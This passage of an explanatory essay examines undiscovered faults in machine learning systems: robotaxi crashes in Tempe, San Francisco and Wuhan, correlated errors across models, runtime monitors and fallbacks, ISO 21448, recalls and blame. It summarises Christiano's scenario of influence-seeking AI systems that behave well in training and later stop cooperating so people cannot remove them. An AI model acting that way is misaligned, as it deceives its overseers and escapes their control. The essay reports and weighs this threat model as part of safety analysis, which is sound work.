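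The deeper difficulty is defining the right property to prove. Bollig observes that proving an animal classifier correct would require a precise mathematical definition of when a picture shows a dog. Anyone who had such a definition would probably not need a neural network. Melo and colleagues propose a safeguard that faces the same problem. A second program examines each output and replaces any unacceptable one with a safe default. This works for any system that always stops, provided someone can define "unacceptable".

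This also supports Rathkopf and Heinrichs's view. Verification can bound a network's answers without sampling, but bounding how far those answers can be from the truth would require defining the correct answer for every possible input.

A proof can also be valid when the property it proves is the wrong one to require. Uber designed its software to discard an object's tracking history whenever the object's label changed, so a proof that the software followed its design would not have revealed that the design was wrong. Verification is most useful for simple rules that hold whatever the network outputs, such as never commanding a speed above a set limit.

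### People have blind spots too

Requiring a system to have no blind spots would rule out people too. Five human drivers passed the same school bus in Austin that the Waymo car passed. Radiologists miss cancers, and witnesses confidently identify the wrong man. So the certainty that a machine has undiscovered faults is not enough reason to reject it. Bystanders have more reason to ask whether the machine or a person would cause fewer and less serious injuries.

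The comparison with people has limits, because we know much less about how networks fail. Driving tests, road signs and second opinions all reflect long experience of human error, and a safeguard designed for tired or distracted people may not work for a network. Every copy of a network also makes the same mistake, which a group of people may not do.

### Some blind spot, or this one?

A driving system may be almost certain to have undiscovered faults, even if a particular one would be easy to find. Similarly, a proofreader can be sure that a 900-page book contains a misprint somewhere and still have no excuse for missing one in the title. No general argument about data, geometry or computation can show that nobody could have found the fault behind a particular accident. To decide that, investigators have to ask what the developers knew, which checks they had the resources to run and whether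 those checks would have exposed the fault.

Some parts of the failure in Tempe were more avoidable than others. Nobody has explained why the classifier kept changing its label for Elaine Herzberg and never settled on "pedestrian". Uber's engineers may have had no way to predict that it would misclassify this person, with this bicycle and in this light. This misclassification comes closest to an unforeseeable error, although a person with a bicycle was not a subtle trigger.

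The engineers had written the rule that discarded an object's history whenever its label changed, so a reviewer could have asked what would happen if the label changed several times in a few seconds, without knowing what sort of object would cause it. The engineers could also have searched recordings of earlier drives for objects with unstable labels and compared each predicted path with where the object actually went. Nobody would have had to label anything by hand, because the recordings already showed where each object was a few seconds later.

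Uber had the material for such a search from its many earlier drives on that route. Its instructors could also have added a bicycle to their rehearsals with dummies, though a single run might not have produced the unstable labels. Uber repaired the rule within six months of the crash, which shows that its engineers could make the car safer without first working out every way its classifier might be wrong. The speed of the repair does not prove that the fault had been easy to find, because by then the engineers knew exactly where to look.

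The Cruise crash is a harder case because test driving was unlikely to reproduce such a rare sequence of events. Still, even without test driving, engineers could have asked an obvious question about the rule that the car should pull over after a side collision: where is the other party?

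## Could a blind spot cause harm on a catastrophic scale?

Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars after one dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, because any of them might have done the same. Only that car met the rare situation that exposed the fault, so only one person was hurt. A catastrophe would mean thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or the loss of an essential supply such as power or food across a country. To cause one, a blind spot would have to affect many systems at once, start a chain of other failures, or go unnoticed in wide use for years.

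### One gap in every copy

A gap in one human driver's knowledge affects one car. Suppose 1,000 drivers each have an independent 1 percent chance of misreading a new kind of road sign. About ten will misread it, and there is almost no chance that more than 30 will. If 1,000 cars instead share software that has a 1 percent chance of misreading the sign, the average is still ten cars, but either all 1,000 will misread it or none will. Copying the software leaves the average harm unchanged but concentrates it in rare, large events. It also makes repairs faster, since Waymo could send its school-bus fix to a whole fleet in under two weeks.

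On the evening of 31 March 2026, 80 to 100 driverless taxis belonging to the Chinese company Baidu stopped in the middle of main roads in Wuhan. According to 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese news report, the cars had lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers, and this triggered a "minimum-risk" rule that made each one stop where it was. Several drivers crashed into the back of the stopped cars. One passenger was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours, and neither the emergency button nor the car's phone brought effective help.

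Stopping may be reasonable for one car that has lost contact, but it is a poor response when a hundred cars do it at once on a city's ring roads. People wrote the rule to stop, and there is no sign a trained network misjudged anything, so this was not clearly a blind spot in the learned part of the system. It does show how one trigger can affect a whole fleet. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) describes a milder case in San Francisco, where holiday gridlock left Waymo cars out of charge and blocking traffic. As fleets grow, any flaw the cars share affects more of them. Waymo had expanded to 15 US cities by August, and its cars kept meeting situations they were not prepared for (*Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches*, The Star, 2026).

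### Different products, similar mistakes

Using different systems should reduce this danger. Suppose ten models each fail 5 percent of people, and their failures are independent. The chance that all ten fail the same person is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion, so this probably happens to nobody on Earth. About 40 percent of people (1 − 0.95¹⁰) would be failed by at least one model, but almost all of them could get a correct result from another. If ten companies instead share one model, it fails the same 5 percent of people at every company.

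*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) measured how far the errors of commercial systems were from being independent. It used results from 2020 to 2022 for three systems on each of eleven datasets of text, images or speech. The systems came from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon. On one speech dataset, the three systems had error rates of 22, 26 and 47 percent. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on 2.7 percent of the recordings, but they all failed on 12.9 percent.

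In many of the collections, the share of cases that all three systems got wrong was about half the error rate of the best system. If the best system failed someone, there was therefore only about an even chance that at least one of the others would work. When one system improved, only 10 percent of the cases it newly got right were ones that both of the others had got wrong, although such cases made up 27 percent of the errors it could have fixed. Human experts do not always provide more variety. In a test on skin conditions, dermatologists' results were even more uniform than the models', though only the models' results became more uniform on darker skin.

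Language models also share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions and 349 models on another. When two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on the first set and 42 percent on the second. If they had picked among the wrong answers at random, they would have matched 33 and 13 percent of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

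The researchers also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the quarter of applicants that its model ranks highest. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.3 percent (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When the firms used a variety of language models, about 20 percent got none, and when they all shared one model, the share was even higher. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job. In a second simulation, where each firm could hire only one person, the people who found jobs were more likely to get one they preferred when the firms shared a model.

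Kish's formula, which statisticians use for overlapping samples, gives the number of independent votes that a group of similar models is worth:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If the errors of k models have an average correlation of r, the models are equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1) × r) independent votes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine models were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.2 votes. Adding more models with the same average correlation could not raise the total above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent.

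*Hidden Clones* (2026) reports a similar result for models that handle both images and text. It estimates that 17 of them count as fewer than three independent voters, and finds that models from the same family make more similar errors than models from different families.

Comparing models two at a time can understate the risk that all of them fail together. Suppose three models each fail two of four questions, and any two of them have exactly one failure in common. All three pairs may share the same failure, in which case every model fails that question, or each pair may share a different one, in which case no question defeats all three models. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models from 21 providers all failed on 5.2 percent of a set of mathematics problems, while a statistical model based on their pairwise correlations predicted 2.3 percent. The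 observed figure comes from only 17 problems, and an error in the answer key would also make every model appear to fail.

Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) object more generally, in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, that models may fail together because some questions are hard, just as two unrelated students may both miss the last question of an exam. When they adjusted for difficulty, much of the excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected. But they estimated difficulty from the models' own answers, which they show can hide real similarity when the models are all alike.

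Kohli measured each question's difficulty by how much 100 people disagreed about it. Difficulty measured this way explained only 7 percent of the gap between the nine models' joint accuracy and what independent voters would achieve, or 14 percent with a finer division. The two findings can both be right, because a question that people find easy and every model gets wrong counts as hard if we judge by the models' answers, but it is also what a shared blind spot would look like. The cause makes no difference to a person whom every system fails, but it affects the remedy, because buying from another supplier helps little if all suppliers' models find the same cases hard.

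### When one failure sets off another

A single failure can become a disaster if it spreads. Perrow developed his theory of normal accidents after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. He argued that serious accidents are bound to happen eventually in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that operators cannot see directly and have to infer. If the system is also tightly coupled, there is no slack, so a fault in one part immediately affects the next, before operators can understand the problem or stop it.

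Slack, such as a spare pump or a clerk who checks a payment before sending it, lowers r, the average number of further failures that each failure causes. If r is less than 1, one initial failure leads to an average of 1 / (1 − r) failures in total, counting the first. That average is two when r is 0.5 and ten when r is 0.9. If r is above 1, the chain can keep growing until no systems are left to disrupt.

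Maas (2018) argues in *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’* that many AI systems meet both of Perrow's conditions. Trained networks are opaque, and programs that trade shares or operate in cyberspace can react to one another faster than a person can intervene. Safeguards can add to the danger, because each extra sensor or automatic shutdown is another part that can fail unnoticed or react unexpectedly. The Wuhan jams, for example, came from a safety rule.

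Maas makes an exception for systems whose results pass through slow human organisations. A biased risk score can seriously harm a defendant, but court officials have time to examine it before they act. The danger is greatest where rivals gain from speed, above all in war. Maas recommends loosening the coupling where possible and using varied designs so that one fault does not affect every system.

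Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe think Perrow was too pessimistic. They point to nuclear submarines, aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are complex and tightly coupled but have not produced the catastrophes his theory predicts. According to You On AI Encyclopedia's *Normal Accidents*, Perrow accepted this evidence but replied that the discipline behind these operations is rare and expensive. Companies that want to run deep learning systems this way would need to learn from near misses, and Maas warns that it may be unclear what a near miss looks like in an opaque system. Car companies can spot near misses more easily than hospitals can, because there is a recording when a taxi brakes late, while a missed diagnosis may leave no sign.

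### A society that cannot recover

*What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, describes a failure from which people could not recover. It starts from the possibility that training will produce some systems that seek influence for its own sake. Such a system would perform well in training because that is a good way to gain influence, so developers would tend to keep it.

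In one scenario, companies and governments hand more and more work to automated systems, including some with blind spots. Now and then a system fails badly, and people fix the problems they can see. If they fix small failures well, they might never get a medium-sized one to warn them of something worse. Eventually society depends on automation so heavily that it could not recover if many systems failed together.

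A war, natural disaster or serious cyberattack might push a few systems outside the conditions they were trained for. Their failures would add to the disturbance, which would push other systems further from their training distribution and make them fail too. Frightened people would also make mistakes.

Blind spots alone could cause this chain of failures, but they don't explain why the damage would be permanent. In Christiano's scenario, the influence-seeking systems stop cooperating once they have more to gain from the collapse, and people then can't get rid of them. Christiano calls this the key difference from a normal accident. He leaves open how often training would produce such systems and warns that any precise vision of catastrophe is very unlikely to come true.

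Software failures could also cause this kind of harm without any influence-seeking. If a city has food for three days but needs ten days to restart deliveries without its software, people will go hungry. How long the restart takes depends on whether anyone still has the skills and equipment to do the work by hand. The drop in detection rates at the Polish clinics may be an early example of people losing such skills.

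### Reasons to doubt it

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think society will have time to adapt. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, and more slowly where errors are dangerous. They examined about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour or outcomes, such as the risk of committing a crime, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical methods.

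They also argue that organisations will not trust a system with important decisions until it has worked well on less important ones, and that institutions learn from failures. After the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices that automated trading may have contributed to, the authorities introduced new circuit breakers, which pause trading. Among driverless-car companies, Uber and Cruise had poor safety records and left the business, while the more cautious Waymo took the lead.

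The driverless-car example is good evidence that a visible accident can stop a careless company. The argument about systems proving themselves is weaker, because a system can build an excellent record without encountering the cases in its blind spot. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Epic's sepsis model to show why hospitals are cautious, but hundreds of hospitals had adopted it before outside researchers reported how many cases it missed. Slow adoption also doesn't prevent dependence, and the extra time helps only if people use it to build backups. Electricity took decades to spread, and few cities could now manage for long without it.

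Narayanan and Kapoor also oppose restricting advanced AI to a few companies, because many products would then share the same weakness, as Windows computers did when worms spread in the 2000s. The research on correlated errors suggests that using a variety of models helps, but less than one would hope. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the best of 15 models got 9.5 percent of the questions wrong, but all 15 failed on only 1.6 percent. However, it is hard to know which model to believe. A majority vote was right 84.3 percent of the time, less often than the best model alone, because models that were wrong usually chose the same wrong answer.

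The essay explicitly excludes military AI, where Maas expects the worst accidents, so its reassurance does not cover targeting systems like Maven.

### The outages of November 2026

Unrelated failures can look like the start of a cascade. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency. The aviation agency's outage grounded flights for hours. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that the US government saw "zero" indication that the outages were linked or that hackers had caused them. The companies found no evidence of a link either, and Microsoft partly blamed a failed server upgrade.

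Coincidence is a more plausible explanation than it may seem. Suppose outages large enough for the national news happen independently, once a week on average. The chance of five or more in a particular week is about 0.4 percent, but the chance of at least one such week in a year is about 17 percent. A cluster like November's would therefore occur about once every six years without a common cause.

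AI may still have played an indirect part. Grantham-Philips and colleagues explain that organisations are rushing to patch security flaws that AI tools have found, and that hurried patches can cause new faults. Walker (2026) concludes in *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* that the outages are probably not connected, but that the weaknesses they reveal might be connected. Neither possibility involves a blind spot in a deep learning system. To show that a blind spot caused an outage, investigators would need to find a model that gave a wrong output, identify the kind of input that caused it and trace how the error led to the outage.

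### What a catastrophe would need

A sudden catastrophe of the kind Christiano describes would need several conditions to hold together in the same systems.

| Condition | Seen by December 2026? |
|---|---|
| Many systems share a gap | Yes, in car fleets and among language models from different companies |
| One event exposes many of them at once | Yes, but only locally, as in Wuhan |
| The systems can do serious harm before people step in | Yes, in driving; possibly in war, where the evidence is incomplete |
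| Failures spread to other kinds of system | No clear case that began with a blind spot in deep learning |
| People can neither restore the service nor manage without it | No |

Robotaxis meet the first three conditions but not the last. Baidu's taxis in Wuhan were off the road for more than three months, and the city managed without them. In July, San Vicente (2026) reported in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* that China had allowed robotaxis to operate again. Language models share many mistakes, but the studies above measured answers to test questions, and a wrong answer does no harm until somebody acts on it. The risk could grow quickly if companies connected these models directly to power grids or payment systems and dismissed the staff who knew how to run those systems by hand.

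Slow harm requires fewer conditions than sudden harm. It can build up without a shock or chain reaction if systems with the same blind spot are widely used and their failures go unnoticed. In the earlier example of a program that always misreads one rare kind of scan, about six patients were injured for every ten million scans. If hospitals used that program on a billion scans a year, it would injure about 600 patients a year, or 6,000 in a decade. The cases would be scattered among thousands of hospitals, most of which would see no more than a few. Researchers might discover the harm only by going back through the records.

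## What limits the harm from blind spots nobody has found?

Nobody can repair a blind spot before finding it, so a program that misreads one rare kind of scan could keep misreading it for years. Developers can still reduce the harm with measures that can help even when nobody knows what the error will be, such as a speed limit or an automatic brake on a vehicle. These measures make the system less useful, and the people who lose out are often not the ones the measures protect.

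### Known and unknown, safe and dangerous

The international standard ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022) addresses this problem for road vehicles. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers electronic and software faults. ISO 21448 covers vehicles that are dangerous without any such fault, because the specification has a gap or the software cannot perceive its surroundings well enough. It explicitly includes machine learning.

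*A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) explains that the standard sorts driving scenarios into four groups. The examples in this table are illustrations.

| | The car is safe | The car is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Developers know the scenario | A person steps onto a crosswalk and the car stops, as it did in tests | Thick fog hides the road from the cameras |
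| Developers do not know it | An odd-looking lorry appears and the car copes | A person pushes a bicycle across the road and her label keeps changing, as in Tempe |

The standard aims to reduce the risk from both dangerous groups. According to Fraunhofer's *Safetronic 2024 Review*, developers must keep gathering knowledge to make the unknown, dangerous group as small as possible. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes one way to do this, in which a program generates awkward layouts in a simulator. When a layout makes the vehicle break a safety limit, the scenario is classed as known and dangerous. Engineers then change the system until the scenario is acceptably safe.

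*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) sets out the standard's other steps. Developers identify hazards, decide how much risk is acceptable, and look for weaknesses and the conditions that trigger them. They test the scenarios they know, drive long distances to look for others, and keep monitoring the vehicles after release. But nobody can measure the group of unknown scenarios directly, and Betschinske and colleagues find no general agreement on how much test driving is enough.

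There are too many rare scenarios to find them all one at a time. The standard also provides for restricting what the vehicle does and handing control to someone else, and these measures can help in scenarios nobody has found.

### Restricting where the system works

An operational design domain keeps a system out of conditions for which developers have little evidence. A driverless taxi company that operates only in dry weather does not have to find its cars' blind spots in snow.

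The restriction fails if the blind spot lies inside the permitted conditions, as it did in Tempe. Developers can also base limits only on features they have thought of, such as weather or type of road. A hospital that does not know its program relies on chest drains has no reason to exclude patients without them. The system must also detect when it is leaving the permitted conditions, for example when snow starts halfway through a journey. A draft of the standard, ISO (2021), lists leaving those conditions and ice on a sensor as events after which a driver or the system must take over or bring the car to a safer state.

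Unlike most safeguards, a lower speed limit helps with almost any error. At a constant braking rate, stopping distance grows with the square of speed. A car braking at 7 metres per second squared needs about 29 metres to stop from 45 miles per hour, but only 9 metres from 25, the limit Uber set when it resumed testing. The lower limit also makes journeys longer for passengers and for drivers stuck behind the car.

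Broad restrictions can rule out safe uses. *When and How Severely* (2026) examined how much sensor noise a driving model could tolerate in six scenarios, and found that a single limit for all six was stricter than necessary in four. Separate limits would allow more driving, but the car would then have to recognise which scenario it was in, and it might get that wrong too.

People outside the area where driverless taxis are permitted can't use the service. If driverless cars do injure fewer pedestrians, pedestrians outside the area also miss out on that protection, whether or not they would have used the taxis.

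### Monitoring the model during use

A runtime monitor is a separate check that raises an alarm when a model seems likely to be wrong. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues sort monitors mainly by what each one examines.

Some monitors examine the model's input. A common design uses a network trained to compress ordinary images and rebuild them. It rebuilds unfamiliar images badly, so a large difference between the original and the copy triggers an alarm. Input monitors are good at catching camera defects and changes in light or weather, but they don't directly measure which inputs the main model is likely to get wrong. Other monitors read the model's activations, the numbers its units pass to one another, and raise an alarm when the pattern differs from those recorded during training.

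A monitor can also check whether successive outputs are consistent. For example, an object should not keep appearing and disappearing between video frames. A similar rule that an object's label should not keep changing might have raised an alarm in Tempe about three seconds before impact.

Ferreira and colleagues argue that developers should judge a monitor by the errors it catches, not by how well it recognises unfamiliar inputs. They add that several published methods did much worse in a later comparison than in the papers that introduced them.

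A program that finds road users in laser scans can miss a pedestrian and still produce a plausible picture of the street, which makes its misses hard to detect. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, built an activation monitor for such a program. The monitor uses simple statistics, such as averages and maximums, from four successive frames to judge whether the program has missed anything in the strip of road ahead. Making the monitor more sensitive also increases false alarms.

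| Frames with a missed object that the monitor catches | False alarms among good frames |
|---|---|
| 50% | 24% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 90% | 64% |
| 95% | 76% |
| 99% | Over 90% |

The recordings have two labelled frames a second, so catching 90 percent of the errors would mean more than one false alarm for every second of faultless driving, too many for a car to brake each time. The program's confidence was worse than guessing at predicting its errors, probably because crowded scenes tend to contain both an object it is very sure of and one it misses. Yatbaz and colleagues present their monitor as an extra signal that takes little computation, and do not claim that it alone could make a car safe.

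*EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) describes a monitor that tries to predict collisions instead of missed objects. The monitor reads the signals that pass between the parts of Baidu's Apollo driving software and estimates whether the car will crash within three seconds. In a simulator, with the threshold set to raise false alarms on about 5 percent of safe frames, it flagged 47 percent of dangerous frames on a highway where other cars cut in, and 76 percent at a busy intersection. Dangerous frames were rare on the highway, so about four in five alarms there were false.

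They then searched for simulated scenes that the monitor got wrong and retrained it on them, which raised the shares it caught to 54 and 78 percent. Monitors evidently have blind spots too, and looking for them takes more work.

Written rules produced the best figures. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) reports that a rule-based monitor caught 29 of 31 silent failures and raised no false alarms in 100 normal driving scenarios, though with only 100 scenarios the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3.6 percent. In one case, the software had stopped reporting a nearby pedestrian who was still in the area. The paper attributes the two misses to a gap in the specification rather than to the monitor, but a pedestrian could be injured either way. In *Drive the Thoughts* (2026), however, a rule-based monitor flagged only four of 15 unsafe driving plans in a challenge set.

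A monitor that keeps learning after release might adapt to new conditions. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) tested one for robots that adjusts its alarm threshold as it goes. In simulation, it raised false alarms in 8 to 9 percent of successful runs, but in 19 to 37 percent when several conditions changed together. On one set of tasks, it flagged 94 percent of failing runs when it adjusted the threshold only after successes, but 29 percent when it adjusted after every run, presumably because failures had come to look normal. Adjusting only after successes requires someone to distinguish them from silent failures, which look the same.

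### An independent fallback

A monitor's alarm prevents harm only if the system then responds safely. Ferreira and colleagues found that most studies of monitors don't cover what happens after the alarm. The usual responses are to hand control to a person, which is dangerous when there are only seconds to react, or to brake hard, which may be dangerous on a motorway. Switching to a simpler program that doesn't use the suspect model would often be better, but a car that relies on a trained network to see may have no such program.

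Some fallbacks work without first detecting that the model has failed. A factory robot can use a laser to measure the distance to the nearest obstacle and stop whenever that distance is less than its braking distance. The rule does not depend on what the obstacle is, so a blind spot in the robot's image recognition cannot keep it from working. A car following the same rule on a street would stop far too often. To make the car treat a pedestrian differently from a moving vehicle, designers have to reintroduce a trained network.

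Volvo's automatic brake was also an independent fallback, but Uber had switched it off before the crash in Tempe. Ferreira and colleagues also describe a simulated test of aircraft taxiing in which a set of monitors kept the plane on the runway every time a network would have steered it off.

A fallback can itself cause harm, as Cruise's pull-over manoeuvre and Baidu's stopping rule did. Uber added its one-second delay to avoid needless braking, which can throw passengers off balance or cause a rear-end crash that harms bystanders in the car behind.

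ISO 21448 includes an example of how to limit that danger. As Betschinske and colleagues explain, an automatic brake should not brake needlessly more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. Suppose people cause one such collision every 2 million kilometres. By the rule of three, the developer would have to drive 6 million kilometres without a single needless stop. That is stricter than necessary, because many needless stops harm nobody. The standard therefore allows a correction:

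permitted rate of needless stops = permitted rate of collisions / chance that a needless stop causes a collision

If the chance is one in ten, the brake may stop needlessly ten times as often, and the test needs only 600,000 kilometres. The result depends on how accurate the estimate of that chance is, and the chance will be higher in dense traffic than on an empty road.

### When layers share a weakness

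In theory, combining a model with a monitor is very effective. Suppose the model errs once in 10,000 cases, the monitor catches 90 percent of the errors, and a fallback prevents harm from every error the monitor catches. In ten million cases, the model makes 1,000 errors and 100 get through, or one per 100,000 cases.

This calculation treats every error as equally likely to be caught. Suppose instead that a share s of the errors comes from a gap in the training data that the monitor shares, so that it catches none of them:

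share of errors that get through = s + (1 − s) × 0.1

| Errors from a shared gap | Errors that get through in ten million cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | 190 | 1 in 53,000 |
| 20% | 280 | 1 in 36,000 |
| 50% | 550 | 1 in 18,000 |

If half of a system's errors come from gaps that its monitor shares, a monitor that catches 90 percent of the other errors catches only 45 percent of the total. It does not protect people whose cases fall in the shared gaps. The developer may not notice, because a test set from the same source as the training data could have the same gaps and still show the monitor catching 90 percent of errors.

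The seriousness of the errors also matters. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 errors are trivial, such as labelling a van as a lorry, and 100 could kill someone. A monitor that catches all the trivial errors and none of the dangerous ones detects 90 percent of the errors but prevents no deaths.

*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) offers some evidence of how far the benefit can shrink. Its monitor checks whether a program that looks for people in photographs can be trusted, by comparing the program's internal values with those of a second, general-purpose vision model. The program and the monitor were trained on the same collection of photographs.

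They set the threshold to produce false alarms on 5 percent of the safe photographs in that collection. On new photographs from the collection, the program missed 35.7 percent of people overall and 15.5 percent in the photographs the monitor accepted, a reduction of 57 percent. In rain, snow and fog, the share missed fell only from 33.9 to 28.6 percent, a reduction of 16 percent. Bad weather is hard for any vision system, so the shared photographs may explain only part of the difference, but a company that measured the benefit only on familiar data would have greatly overestimated it.

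Layers of protection work better when they have less in common. A laser that measures distance adds more protection to a camera network than a second camera network trained on the same pictures. Betschinske and colleagues note that developers may use redundancy to reduce testing only if the parts share no failure modes, or if the calculation accounts for the ones they share. Showing either requires knowing how the system works inside, so a hospital or taxi company that buys a sealed product cannot check this alone.

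Checking alarms is also a burden. At a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, the monitor in the example would raise about 500,000 false alarms in ten million cases to catch 900 errors. In a hospital, staff would have to deal with them, and patients might wait longer for results. On the road, false alarms would burden passengers and nearby drivers.

### Releasing a system in stages

A company can release a system to a few users or in one city before expanding. Fewer people are then exposed to an error before somebody notices it, although the error itself is no less likely.

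Suppose a blind spot injures one person in every 100,000 uses, and the company takes 30 days after the first injury to find the cause and stop the system. At a million uses a day, the system injures about ten people a day, or about 300 before the company stops it. If the company starts with 10,000 uses a day, the first injury comes after about ten days on average, and the system injures only about three more people in the 30 days after that.

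Staged release works less well for very rare harms. If the rate were one in ten million, the small release would run for an average of 1,000 days before the first injury. Few companies would wait that long. The calculation also assumes that someone recognises that the system caused the injury, which may never happen with a missed diagnosis.

The early stage of a rollout must also include the situations the system will face later. For example, a pilot program in Phoenix cannot reveal a blind spot in snow. Waymo's faulty school-bus software had reached most of the fleet before the first known case of the fault. To catch such a fault earlier, a company would have to limit an update to a small number of cars until they had encountered many school buses.

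Delay does harm if the new system is better than what it replaces. Patients may miss a more accurate diagnosis, and pedestrians may face human drivers for longer. People in the pilot city also take on the early risk, while people elsewhere benefit from what the company learns. Bystanders in the pilot city usually have no more say in this than bystanders elsewhere.

### Learning from reports and recalls

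After a harm is discovered, a report can warn regulators, and a recall can protect people who have not yet encountered the same fault. In the United States, the version of NHTSA's crash-reporting order that took effect in June 2025 gives companies running driverless cars five days to report serious crashes, such as those involving a death or a pedestrian. Under federal recall rules, a manufacturer that concludes its vehicles have a safety defect must notify the agency within five working days.

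The EU's Medical Device Regulation gives manufacturers up to 15 days to report a serious incident, or 10 if someone has died. The EU's AI Act sets the same limits for systems it classes as high-risk, although the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay the rules for those systems.

These deadlines start only when a company learns of an incident or concludes that it has a defect. Waymo filed its school-bus recall after the cars had the fix, so the recall was mainly a public record. A failure that nobody notices may never trigger a deadline. To find collapsed lungs that the program missed, a hospital would have to look for patients whom it had cleared and who later returned with the condition.

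Monitors can supply additional warnings. Ferreira and colleagues suggest saving the cases a monitor flags and using them to retrain the model. That is sensible, but the saved cases leave out every error the monitor missed. Adding near misses that people noticed, or a random sample of ordinary cases, would help capture some of those errors.

Reporting takes staff time, and a company that reports candidly may look worse than a rival that notices fewer problems. Recalls can also take away a useful service. Waymo could repair its cars with a software update, but a hospital that has to switch off a scan-reading program may have too few radiologists to replace it. Its patients would then wait longer for a diagnosis.

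## Who is to blame when nobody foresaw the harm, and who pays?

Speed limits, monitors and recalls reduce the number of people a blind spot injures, but some will still get hurt. They may want someone to answer for the injury, and they may need money for treatment or lost wages. Under both morality and law, the person at fault usually has to answer for the injury and pay for it. Fault is hard to assign when a blind spot causes the injury, because the system's designers did not know about it.

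### Blame for an error nobody could predict

Rathkopf and Heinrichs, who define strange errors in *Trustworthy AI*, also ask who is to blame for them. On most philosophical accounts, people deserve blame for a harm only if they were aware of the likely consequences of their actions and of why those consequences mattered morally. Engineers cannot tell what a strange error will look like or what will trigger it, so they lack that awareness.

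Ignorance does not always excuse people. A driver who never has the car's brakes checked may not know that they are worn, but still deserves blame for not finding out. Philosophers call this failure a "benighting omission". Rathkopf and Heinrichs argue that without a general theory of what misleads trained networks, engineers had no way to learn about strange errors beforehand, and so cannot be blamed on these grounds.

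Rathkopf and Heinrichs qualify this conclusion. Many errors are not strange, and engineers are partly to blame for these ordinary errors if they test carelessly or ignore their test results when deciding where to use a system. Engineers also know that strange errors happen, even though they cannot predict them, and are to blame if they leave that uncertainty out of their risk analysis. Anyone who hides the problem from patients is also to blame. Rathkopf and Heinrichs suggest that patients may need to hear about strange errors before they agree to the use of a medical system, but a pedestrian has no comparable chance to agree or refuse.

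Blame is also hard to assign because so many people are involved. In medicine, one company often trains a general model, another group adapts it to a medical task, and a hospital uses it. Rathkopf and Heinrichs therefore recommend finding ways to compensate victims without first identifying a culprit, while also trying to hold bad actors liable. They accept that some victims may want to see somebody punished when nobody deserves it, which the philosopher John Danaher calls a "retribution gap".

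An engineer who never uses optimisation to search for triggers has skipped a check that might have exposed the error, so it is too strong to claim that engineers could have done nothing. That excuse is strongest for developers who searched hard with the methods available at the time. It does not apply to the network that relied on chest drains, because a radiologist found that fault simply by reviewing the network's mistakes.

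### Releasing a system with unknown faults

A victim might reply that the developer knew the system had undiscovered faults and released it anyway. Suppose every earlier version of a scan-reading program turned out to have blind spots. The developer cannot say which scans the next version will misread, but has good reason to expect it will misread some and a few patients will suffer. Patients can fairly ask the developer to justify releasing it.

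That does not make the release wrong. An ambulance service knows that one of its vehicles will eventually hit somebody, but few people would blame the service if its drivers take proper care and save many more lives. The reply therefore shows that developers have to answer for taking the risk, but it doesn't establish that they deserve blame for each injury.

Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, argues that people who hand a task to a machine can be responsible for what it does even if they could not control or foresee the outcome at the time. The theory treats the use of an autonomous system as delegation. A manager who asks an assistant to arrange a meeting gives up control over the details, because that is the purpose of delegating, but still has to answer for the result.

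According to Porter, people delegate to the system at three levels. Users start it, regulators approve it and set limits on acceptable risk, and engineers decide its goals, data and tests. Porter argues that all of them share responsibility for a harm as if they had caused it personally, because the machine takes their place and acts with their authority. Merely starting something would not make a person responsible, just as someone who organises a cricket match is not responsible when the ball knocks a fielder unconscious.

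Whether these people deserve blame is a separate question. To escape it, they must meet all three of Porter's conditions:

1. They were not negligent.
2. Their risk assessment considered moral values, such as whether the risk falls unfairly on certain people, as well as the likelihood and severity of harm.
3. The purpose of using the system was good enough to justify the risk to others.

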